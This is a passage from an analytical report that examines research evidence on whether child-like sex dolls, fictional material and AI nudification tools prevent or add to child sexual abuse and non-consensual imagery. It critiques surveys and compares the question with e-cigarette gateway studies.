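Many abusers aren't paedophiles. Seto estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of sex offenders against children are paedophiles. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, a 2023 review by Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, gives a lower range for imprisoned offenders, with attraction to children as the main or only motive for 25 to 50 per cent. Even an outlet that stopped every offender of this kind would therefore leave between 40 and 75 per cent of offenders unaffected. These include many who abuse children in their own families. According to Seto, such men on average show neither paedophilia nor a high sex drive,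 and his model does not easily explain their motives.

Cantor's remark about desperation fits the model, since low mood is one of its facilitators. But relieving distress may not be enough. In an experiment Seto describes, 48 men with no history of offending listened to sad, neutral or cheerful music and then to sexual stories, some involving coercion. Coercion usually dampened the men's arousal, but less so after sad or cheerful music than after neutral music. The study was small and did not concern children, so it is only a hint that cheerful moods matter as well as sad ones.

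### Owners of child-like dolls

Harper and Lievesley (2022) made the first direct comparison of people with and without an artificial outlet in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*. They anonymously surveyed 85 men who owned a child-like doll and 120 who were attracted to children but owned no doll, recruiting them through online forums for doll owners and for people attracted to children. Of the non-owners, 79 per cent said they were interested in having one.

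To measure proclivity to abuse, the researchers used a scale that presents five hypothetical abuse scenarios. After each, participants rate from 1 to 7 how aroused they would be, how likely they would be to do the same, and how much they would enjoy it. The men also answered questions about their actual offending since age 18.

| What the men reported | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Overall proclivity score | 2.14 | 3.00 |
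| Expected arousal | 2.61 | 3.94 |
| Likelihood of doing the same | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Expected enjoyment | 2.37 | 3.16 |
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 15 of 74 | 16 of 102 |
| Obtaining or viewing indecent images of children | 36 of 74 | 63 of 101 |

The owners scored lower on every part of the scale, as supporters of an outlet would expect. But only 38 owners and 41 non-owners completed it. The survey let people skip questions, and men whose answers would have been most damaging had the strongest reason to skip these.

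The answers about actual offending show no such advantage. About 20 per cent of owners and 16 per cent of non-owners reported sexual contact with someone under 16. With samples this small, the owners' true rate could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower than the non-owners' to 16 points higher. Fewer owners reported viewing indecent images, but chance could explain that difference too. The survey also didn't ask whether the offences happened before or after the man got his doll, so even a clear difference would not show whether having a doll affected offending.

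The proclivity results depend on the method of analysis. After the researchers adjusted for age, the gap between owners and non-owners in how likely they said they were to act could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for all their measured variables together, owners expected to enjoy abuse more than comparable non-owners did, the reverse of the raw result. That analysis is unreliable because it fitted 20 variables to at most 79 people. For example, it implies that one extra point on a four-point personality scale multiplies the odds of owning a doll by more than 8,000.

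Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same data. Harper and Lievesley write that they found no specific evidence that dolls protect children, and none that dolls increase risk. *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?* (2026), a summary from their university, Nottingham Trent, gives the same conclusion. But the 2023 review, which Harper and Lievesley wrote with two colleagues, calls the results "supportive of a potentially cathartic effect". The more cautious reading is right, since the lower scores came from fewer than half of the owners and the reports of actual offending did not match them.

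The men who owned dolls may have differed from the non-owners before they bought one, which could explain the gap in scores even if all the answers were honest. Some of the non-owners came from forums where people attracted to children seek support from one another, and people who seek support may be struggling more than others. Buying a doll takes money, privacy and a willingness to risk trouble with the law, since it is illegal to import one into the United Kingdom.

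Owners also had a motive to seem harmless, as Harper and Lievesley acknowledge, because legislators were debating whether to ban the dolls. When asked to describe any uses for their dolls beyond sex and emotional closeness, only one of the 85 owners mentioned preventing an offence. More might have said this if asked directly, but few seem to have thought of the doll mainly as a way to prevent an offence.

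### Stated proclivity and actual behaviour

Harper and Lievesley know of no research that connects scores on their scale with actual offending. They also point out that a man attracted to children will naturally report arousal at a scenario involving a child, just as other men would at one involving an adult. His arousal doesn't show whether he would act on the attraction. The question of whether he would do the same thing is more relevant, but it asks people to predict their own behaviour in a situation that many of them have spent years avoiding.

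Surveys of the general public have the same problem. In *The Propensity for Deviant Sexual Behavior in the General Population*, a German study, 6 per cent of the 206 men surveyed, or about 12, indicated some likelihood of having sex with a child. Some may have misread the question or answered carelessly, as in the gun and voting surveys, and others may have lied to look better.

A study of adult-like dolls, which are far easier to own openly, has similar weaknesses. Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, compared 158 male doll owners from online forums with 135 male non-owners recruited through the survey company Prolific. The abstract reports that owners had a lower proclivity for sexual aggression. But the raw scores were nearly the same, at 1.74 for owners and 1.82 for non-owners on a seven-point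 scale. The reported difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for about 20 other characteristics.

Some of those adjustments could hide harm. Owners were more likely to see women as sex objects and to feel entitled to sex. If dolls encourage those attitudes, comparing owners with non-owners who share them leaves out part of the dolls' effect. If the men held the attitudes before buying a doll, the adjustment is reasonable. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which came first.

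The two groups also had different reasons to take part. The advertisement invited owners to help test whether social beliefs about doll owners were accurate, which may have attracted men who wanted to defend the hobby. The non-owners were members of the public who were paid £2.40 each. Even without these flaws, the results would be hard to apply to men attracted to children, because most of the owners could legally have had sex with a willing partner, and some did.

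### Reviews that found little to review

In *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (2019), a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Brown and Shelling called the idea that dolls lead users from abuse images to contact offending "currently unproven". They also found no evidence that dolls help prevent abuse, but thought it reasonable to assume that dolls could make abuse more likely by numbing users to the harm it does. Harper and Lievesley object that Brown and Shelling favoured one of two equally untested possibilities. The objection is fair as a point about evidence, but a government deciding whether to allow a new product may still prefer to put children's safety first.

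Lievesley and colleagues reviewed research on a wider range of fictional material, including stories, drawings, virtual characters and dolls. They found little data on how people attracted to children use any of it. For related groups, mainly users of ordinary pornography, they report no meaningful association between use and sexual aggression. They argue that researchers should study how often, how intensely and why people use such material, as well as what it depicts. This would help test the outlet hypothesis, because a man who reads a story once a month when he feels at risk of offending may respond very differently from one who spends every evening making images.

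Dolls, stories and generated images may also have different effects. If the ability to make new images on request leads users to want more extreme ones, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues fear, a study of doll owners might not detect that effect.

### People who view recordings of abuse

Ó Ciardha and colleagues draw much of their evidence of escalation from *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022). In 2021, Insoll and colleagues recruited people through search engines on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' identities. The Protect Children survey recruited people the same way. Of the 1,546 respondents whose answers they analysed, 42 per cent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 58 per cent had at some time been afraid that viewing might lead them to sexual acts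 with a child or adult.

These answers are alarming because such contact can lead to extortion or abuse. But the survey did not cover why people sought contact or whether they met a child in person. The 42 per cent includes 19 per cent who had sought contact only rarely and about 10 per cent who had done so weekly or nearly every time they viewed.

The survey was opened 108,330 times, but only 9,282 people began answering and 4,044 submitted it. The researchers then dropped those with missing answers and those who did not report using CSAM. The survey's title, "Help us to help you", may also have made people troubled by their behaviour more likely to respond. Others will have stopped answering for fear that the police would trace them.

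Careless answers would inflate the result. The question about contact had five possible answers, and only "never" counted as no, so someone clicking at random would have an 80 per cent chance of being counted as having sought contact. If a tenth of respondents did that, the figure among the rest would be about 38 per cent. Respondents who hid that they had sought contact would lower the result, and Insoll and colleagues think the real figure may be higher than 42 per cent.

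The survey also has no comparison group of people with the same attraction who did not view CSAM. Among respondents who viewed it only occasionally, 23 per cent had sought contact, compared with 61 per cent of daily viewers. Frequent viewing may have made people more likely to approach children, or a stronger interest in children may have caused both the viewing and the approaches.

If viewing escalates to seeking contact over time, the share who had sought contact should also rise with how long people had been viewing. It was 29 per cent among those who had been viewing for up to four weeks, 52 per cent at one to six months, 41 per cent at two years and 47 per cent at five years or more. This fits an early rise better than a steady climb, but these were different people at each stage, and the survey missed those who had stopped viewing because they were no longer searching.

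All of this evidence predates the wide availability of image generators and concerns recordings of real children. A person who searches for such recordings has already broken the law and accepted that a child was harmed. The results may not apply to someone who has refused to search for them and wants a fictional alternative.

### How often image offenders also abuse children

Insoll and colleagues report that estimates of the share of image offenders who have also committed contact offences range from 1 to 85 per cent. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Seto and two other researchers, which combined earlier studies and found that 12 per cent of image offenders had an official record of a contact offence against a child. In studies that asked offenders directly, 55 per cent admitted one. Official records miss unreported abuse, and self-reports reveal more of it, though some confessions may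 be false.

Neither figure shows whether viewing images caused the abuse. Some people began viewing only after they had abused a child. To know whether viewing raises or lowers risk, researchers would also need the rate of abuse among people with the same attraction who don't view. For example, using invented numbers, if 12 per cent of viewers committed a contact offence, viewing would be associated with less abuse if the rate among comparable non-viewers were 20 per cent, and with more if it were 5 per cent. Studies of convicted image offenders can't provide the rate for non-viewers.

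Seto's model helps explain why rates vary so much between studies. Among people convicted of image offences, those with a longer criminal history are more likely to offend again, whether with images or in person. A sample with many such people should therefore contain more contact offenders, even if everyone in it viewed the same material.

Press reports are even weaker evidence. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) examined 25 newspaper articles about people caught with virtual material, mostly cartoons and computer-generated pictures. All but seven of the cases also involved non-virtual CSAM. One man with more than 30,000 virtual images said he could see himself committing worse offences because of them, including against children.

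The overlap suggests that virtual material often fails to replace recordings among people who get caught. But police are more likely to catch people who download recordings, because companies and investigators look for those files. A man who used only drawings he made himself would rarely appear in a newspaper, whether or not they calmed him.

### What a better study could look like

There are probably too few owners of child-like dolls for state bans to show whether the dolls affect abuse. Individual US states have begun to ban them at different times, so researchers could compare reported abuse between states, as Brown and colleagues did with pornography viewing. But if a state had 500 owners and a ban led ten of them to abuse a child, those ten cases would be undetectable among thousands of others, even if every victim came forward.

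Following individuals over time is more promising. Harper and Lievesley recommend measuring people before they get a doll and at regular intervals afterwards, ideally starting at the point of purchase. Researchers could study synthetic images the same way without supplying any material. They could use prevention services to recruit people who are attracted to children, and ask them every month what material they had used, how distressed they were, how much they drank, how much time they spent alone with children, and whether they had tried to contact a child. They could then compare each person's months with and without synthetic material. The order of events would be clearer than in any existing study, although a bad month might still be why someone turned to the images.

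Such a study has to protect both children and participants, and the two aims conflict. Insoll and colleagues avoided asking for ages, names or details of offences, because people would have refused to answer. If participants are fully anonymous, researchers can't help a child in danger, but asking for names may drive away the participants who matter most. Participants could make up their own codes, as Harper and Lievesley's did, so that researchers could link their monthly answers without names. The study would also need to offer everyone treatment from the start and explain clearly when a researcher would have to break confidentiality.

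A randomised trial could avoid AI-generated abuse imagery by testing only material that met the conditions set by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, in a country where it was legal. That would exclude Australia, for instance, which criminalises even written material of this kind. Participants would all receive therapy, and a randomly chosen group would also receive the fictional material. Researchers would also need to compare the material with other treatments, such as drugs that reduce sex drive. Seto notes some support for these drugs but wants stronger studies of them too.

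A trial that counted actual abuse would have to be large. If 2 per cent of participants in ordinary treatment abused a child within a year, and the material halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That estimate is optimistic, because much abuse never comes to light. A smaller trial would have to rely on warning signs, such as attempts to contact children, and researchers would first have to show that those signs predict abuse.

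An ethics committee would probably exclude men with a history of contact offending and men with unsupervised access to children, at least at first. In Seto's model these men are the most likely to offend, so a successful trial would show that the material was safe for lower-risk men, but not that it protected the children most at risk.

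## Do these tools draw in people who took no part before?

A trial of men already attracted to children could not show whether image generators draw in people who had never taken part in abuse, the newcomers in the net-change account. A tool can bring in newcomers in two ways. It can make an activity cheaper, easier or safer, so that people who were mildly tempted but never bothered now try it. It can also lead people to find the activity acceptable, which is called normalization.

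The cost route can bring in many people while everyone's opinion stays the same. Suppose that a person takes part when

appeal > effort + risk + disapproval

Disapproval covers the person's own conscience and what they expect others to think. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, the appeal of making a fake nude of a classmate is 40 for 30 pupils, 20 for 120, 10 for 250, and zero for the other 600.

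| Situation | Effort | Risk | Disapproval | Total cost | Pupils who take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photo by hand | 18 | 5 | 12 | 35 | 30 |
| One-click app | 1 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 150 |
| One-click app, weaker norms | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 400 |

The app increases the number who take part from 30 to 150 even though the pupils disapprove exactly as much as before, so a survey of their attitudes would find no change. If norms had weakened without the app, nobody else would have taken part, because the burden of editing by hand would still be 26. Once the app exists, the same weakening brings in 250 more, because disapproval matters most when little else is holding people back.

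### How easy it has become

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image with almost no effort. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes how making such images once took editing software and patience but now takes seconds. In one room on the messaging service Telegram, which had more than 220,000 participants, a bot returned a fake five to seven seconds after someone uploaded a photograph of a woman. Telegram bots charged in a virtual currency called diamonds, which users could also earn by inviting other people.

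The same history describes a South Korean middle-school student who commissioned a fake sexual image of two 15-year-old girls in 2021, then learned the technique, made 177 such images and sold them through Telegram. Whoever made the first image probably lost a customer, but many more images were made, so displacement and expansion happened together.

People can also try nudification tools without paying. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten nudification sites and found that they give away a few images before asking users to buy credits. People with more technical skill can download a model instead. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 models for making fake images of real people, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models it analysed in detail, 96 per cent targeted women, and the targets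 included Instagram users with few followers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, also concludes that the barrier to making such pictures is now remarkably low.

Use appears to have grown quickly. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. A year later, a German think tank put visits to the ten most popular sites at over 38 million, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The two lists may not contain the same sites, and one person can make many visits, so the number of users may not have risen nearly fourfold.

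### How many teenagers have used them?

Teenagers are the clearest newcomers, since few could have made a convincing fake nude before these tools existed. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. In it, 55.3 per cent said they had made at least one image with a nudification tool, and 36.3 per cent said someone had made such an image of them without their consent.

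In Steel's results, the 55.3 per cent is the share of teenagers who had made pictures of themselves, not the share who had digitally undressed a classmate. Some had also made pictures of their peers, with or without permission, and boys did so more than girls. Most use seems to have been occasional.

Other surveys found far fewer victims. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 a few months before Steel's survey. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish and a British survey, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a ten-country survey.

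| Where the figure appears | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13–17 | Someone made a fake nude of them without consent | 36% |
| *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* | Young people in Spain | Someone made AI nudes of them before they turned 18 | 20% |
| *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* | British teenagers | They had "experienced" nude deepfakes | 13% |
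| Thorn | 724 Americans aged 13–17 | They had been victims of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 16,000 people in ten countries | Someone made intimate images of them without consent | 2.2% |

Wording explains part of the spread between surveys. People could say they had "experienced" a deepfake after seeing one of somebody else. Thorn described deepfake nudes as realistic-looking pictures of a real person, while Steel asked about software that shows what people might look like without clothing, which a teenager could take to include a crude joke app. Steel also offered five answers, from "never" to "on a regular basis", and counted only "never" as no, so careless answers would inflate the rate, as in Insoll and colleagues' survey. But even if a fifth of the sample had answered at random, the rate among the rest would be about 49 per cent.

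Sampling probably matters more. The survey company showed the form to 9,098 parents, who could read every question before deciding, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. If none of the other parents' children had ever used such a tool, the rate across the whole group would be about 6 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the rate could depend on which parents agreed.

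Although the company had recruited respondents through their parents as suitable candidates, 264 of the 936 who went on to take the survey gave an age outside the 13-to-17 range. Steel removed them, but since more than a quarter had reported an ineligible age, others may have given a false age and stayed in. The company gives panel members rewards such as gift cards, so some adults may have answered in their children's place.

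Steel's figures also fit badly with what teenagers report about related behaviour. In Steel's survey, 44 per cent had shared a nudified picture of themselves, but only 13 per cent of the teenagers Thorn surveyed had ever shared any sexual picture of themselves. Only 8 per cent of Thorn's teenagers knew anyone who had made a deepfake nude of themselves. If 55 per cent of American teenagers had really made one, a teenager with five randomly chosen friends would have a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them had. The gap is too wide to be explained by secrecy between friends alone.

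Rates of ordinary sexting also vary widely. In *Active, Passive, and Non-Sexting Adolescents*, half of a German sample had sent an explicit picture of themselves or someone else, whereas a meta-analysis that Steel cites found that about 15 per cent of young people had sent one. The German researchers warn that differing definitions make such studies hard to compare.

The true American figure for early 2025 was probably much closer to Thorn's than to Steel's. Some respondents may have been too ashamed to answer truthfully, which would make Thorn's too low, and visits to the sites have grown since. Even 6 per cent of American teenagers would be more than a million people.

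### What would they have done without the tool?

Steel did not ask this question, and no other survey seems to have. The motives young people give offer some clues. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the few adolescents who admit making fake nudes of their peers mention arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying.

Without these tools, people who make fake nudes out of curiosity or arousal would usually have only imagined them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that the tools turn what might have remained a private fantasy about a classmate into a picture that other people can see. Such pictures replace nothing harmful, so almost every one adds to the harm. A bully, however, might otherwise have spread a rumour or posted an insulting photograph, in which case the fake nude replaces another cruelty, though it may well be worse.

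People who wanted revenge often already had other ways to get it. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* is based partly on interviews with ten people who had made and shared sexual images of others without their consent. One had real sexual pictures of a woman and altered some of them to look worse. Another posted fakes of an ex-partner on WhatsApp and was tempted to put them on pornography sites to damage the ex-partner's career. The interviewee with real pictures could have shared them unaltered, so the software probably was not what led that person to abuse, but it made the abuse more severe.

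AI images most plausibly replace real ones when teenagers make pictures of themselves. A teenager may send a boyfriend a fake nude instead of a real one, and if it leaks, it at least doesn't show their actual body. But classmates may believe it is real, an extortionist can use it just as well, and it is still illegal under US federal law. Steel's survey doesn't show whether these teenagers sent fewer real pictures, or whether some who would never have sent a real one felt safe sending a fake.

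In its 2023 research, Thorn found that 17 per cent of teenagers had shared nude pictures of themselves, compared with 13 per cent in its autumn 2024 survey. This is weak evidence that fakes are replacing real pictures, because the questions were similar but not identical, the samples were different, and Thorn does not suggest that fakes caused the change.

### A ban that could become a natural experiment

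A European Union ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026 prohibits AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, as well as CSAM, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, against making this material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

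Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten biggest nudifier sites were still open to visitors in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Only one, a site under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

If regulators close the sites, researchers could compare visits from the EU with visits from elsewhere, as Brown and colleagues did for Pornhub. The EU accounted for more than 6 million of the 38 million visits in October 2026, which gives them a baseline. A fall in the EU alone would suggest that many users leave when access gets harder. But it could overstate how many people stopped, because some would use VPNs and others could keep using models they had already downloaded. The ban may also teach some people that the pictures are illegal, which would change norms or perceived risk as well as access.

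### Have norms changed?

Measuring a change in norms requires asking comparable people the same question at two different times. Most statements about AI and sexual norms rely instead on a single survey or a prediction. Steel, for instance, urges policymakers to consider the "normalization" of these images, but the survey covered what teenagers had done, not what they thought of it.

In Thorn's survey, 84 per cent of young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 7 per cent said it depends, and 9 per cent said they do no harm. Those who saw no harm most often explained that the pictures are not real. Most respondents thought it illegal for a minor to make such a picture, although 23 per cent believed it was legal for minors to make one of themselves. So the tools spread while most young people disapproved, as the cost route predicts. The survey cannot show whether disapproval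 was stronger a few years earlier.

Public confusion about the law is also limited evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which 40 per cent of adults either wrongly believed AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure. But someone can be wrong about the law and still find the images repugnant, and one survey can't show whether confusion is growing. If confusion does lead anyone to take part, it probably does so mainly by making the activity seem less risky, and a public information campaign could reduce that effect without changing anyone's morals.

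According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the IWF reported in 2024 that some offenders discussed showing AI images to people who had not offended, as a "gateway" to recordings of real abuse. This is good evidence of what those offenders intend, but it doesn't show how many people they have tried it on or whether it worked.

### Does viewing escalate?

A gateway effect would also require that users move on to more harmful material. de Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, looked for signs of this in a survey of 228 men aged 18 to 35 who watched pornography, most of them students. For each of 20 types of content, the men rated how often they watched it and how arousing they found it, both from 0 to 4. The researchers then calculated:

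escalation score = viewing frequency × (4 − arousal)

A man who watches something all the time scores 4 × 3 = 12 if he finds it only slightly arousing and 0 if he finds it very arousing. The score is based on the idea that people who have become used to one kind of pornography keep watching it, or look for something stronger, after it stops exciting them.

Despite its name, the score does not measure change, because each man answered only once. De Roos and Willkomm say that testing for change would require following people over time, and that curiosity could also produce a high score. The score seems mostly to reflect how popular each category is. The men's highest average, 3.16 out of 16, was for oral sex, and the average for sex with children was 0.04. The researchers argue, though, that escalation was disproportionately high for more extreme categories, such as violent sex, once they allowed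 for how few men watched them.

The study's most worrying result concerns a cluster of unusual interests that includes hentai. Men who scored higher on this cluster were more likely to have searched for pornography showing children, and the researchers suggest that such specialised content could be an early warning sign. But only two of the 228 men had made such a search, so the correlation depends on two people. About 93 men had watched hentai, so even if both searchers were among them, about 98 per cent of hentai viewers had made no such search. The study did not ask about AI-generated material.

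Men who have offended often describe their history as escalation. Stewart, Dixon and Tyler (2026), in *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, interviewed nine men in treatment in New Zealand and identified escalation from legal to illegal behaviour as one of five themes. The interviews can show how escalation felt to these men, but not how often it happens, because men who watched the same pornography and went no further were not in treatment. Some of the men also traced their beliefs to childhood abuse that nobody around them had treated as wrong, so their sense of what was normal had formed long before they went online.

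### What e-cigarettes can teach

Public health researchers have faced the same question about e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. Smokers could switch to a less harmful product, but teenagers who would never have smoked could start vaping and move on to cigarettes.

Randomised trials have largely settled whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, estimates that about 6 in 100 people who use patches or gum quit, compared with 8 to 11 in 100 who use nicotine e-cigarettes. Everyone in these trials already smoked, so they provide no evidence on whether e-cigarettes draw in people who didn't smoke before.

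A 2017 review in JAMA Pediatrics by Soneji and colleagues combined nine cohort studies, which follow the same people over time. About 30 per cent of young people who had tried e-cigarettes went on to start smoking, compared with 8 per cent of those who had not. A gateway effect would produce that gap, but so would selection, because a teenager who takes risks, or whose friends smoke, is more likely to try both products. The researchers still found a large difference after adjusting for many such factors, but they could only adjust for what the studies had measured.

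Population trends help to judge between the two explanations. If vaping caused the whole gap of 22 percentage points, then for every 100 teenagers who took it up, 22 extra would start smoking. In the US government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from under 2 per cent in 2011 to over 27 per cent in 2019. At that rate, the rise of about 26 points should have led nearly 6 more students in every 100 to start smoking. Over the same period, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from about 16 to about 6 per cent.

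That comparison is rough, since many people who try a cigarette never smoke regularly, and higher taxes and anti-smoking campaigns were reducing smoking anyway. The comparison makes a large gateway effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The share of students using any tobacco product, including e-cigarettes, rose from about 24 to 31 per cent over the same years, so the total market grew while its most dangerous part shrank.

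The later figures also give supporters of substitution reason for caution. By 2024 vaping among high-school students had fallen to about 8 per cent and smoking to below 2 per cent. If vaping had been the main thing keeping teenagers off cigarettes, smoking should have risen when vaping fell.

Research on AI products has only parts of this evidence:

| Kind of evidence | E-cigarettes | AI products |
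|---|---|---|
| Trials with people who already take part | Smokers quit more often | Trials of chatbots for loneliness and depression, but apparently none that counts paid sex or use of abuse imagery |
| Cohorts that include people who have not taken part | Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later | Year-long studies of companion users' loneliness, but apparently none of new users of nudification tools |
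| Population trends in both products | Yearly surveys of vaping and smoking | Website visits, company revenue and reports of abuse imagery, rarely with a matching measure of the human activity |

For nudification tools, the equivalent of the tobacco survey would be a yearly survey of teenagers with separate questions about fakes and about real intimate pictures shared without consent. If fakes replace real pictures, leaks of real ones should fall as the tools spread. If making fakes leads people to leak real pictures too, those leaks should rise. If the same teenagers are inclined to do both, users of the tools would be more likely than others to leak real pictures, but the total number of leaks would not change.

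Thorn's yearly research on minors could become such a series, but its questions about AI have changed. In 2023, 11 per cent of those aged 9 to 17 thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10 per cent preferred not to say. In the separate survey of 13- to 20-year-olds a year later, 7 per cent personally knew someone who had made such images of another minor. Teenagers can suspect classmates without knowing who did it, so the lower figure doesn't mean that fewer teenagers were making these images.
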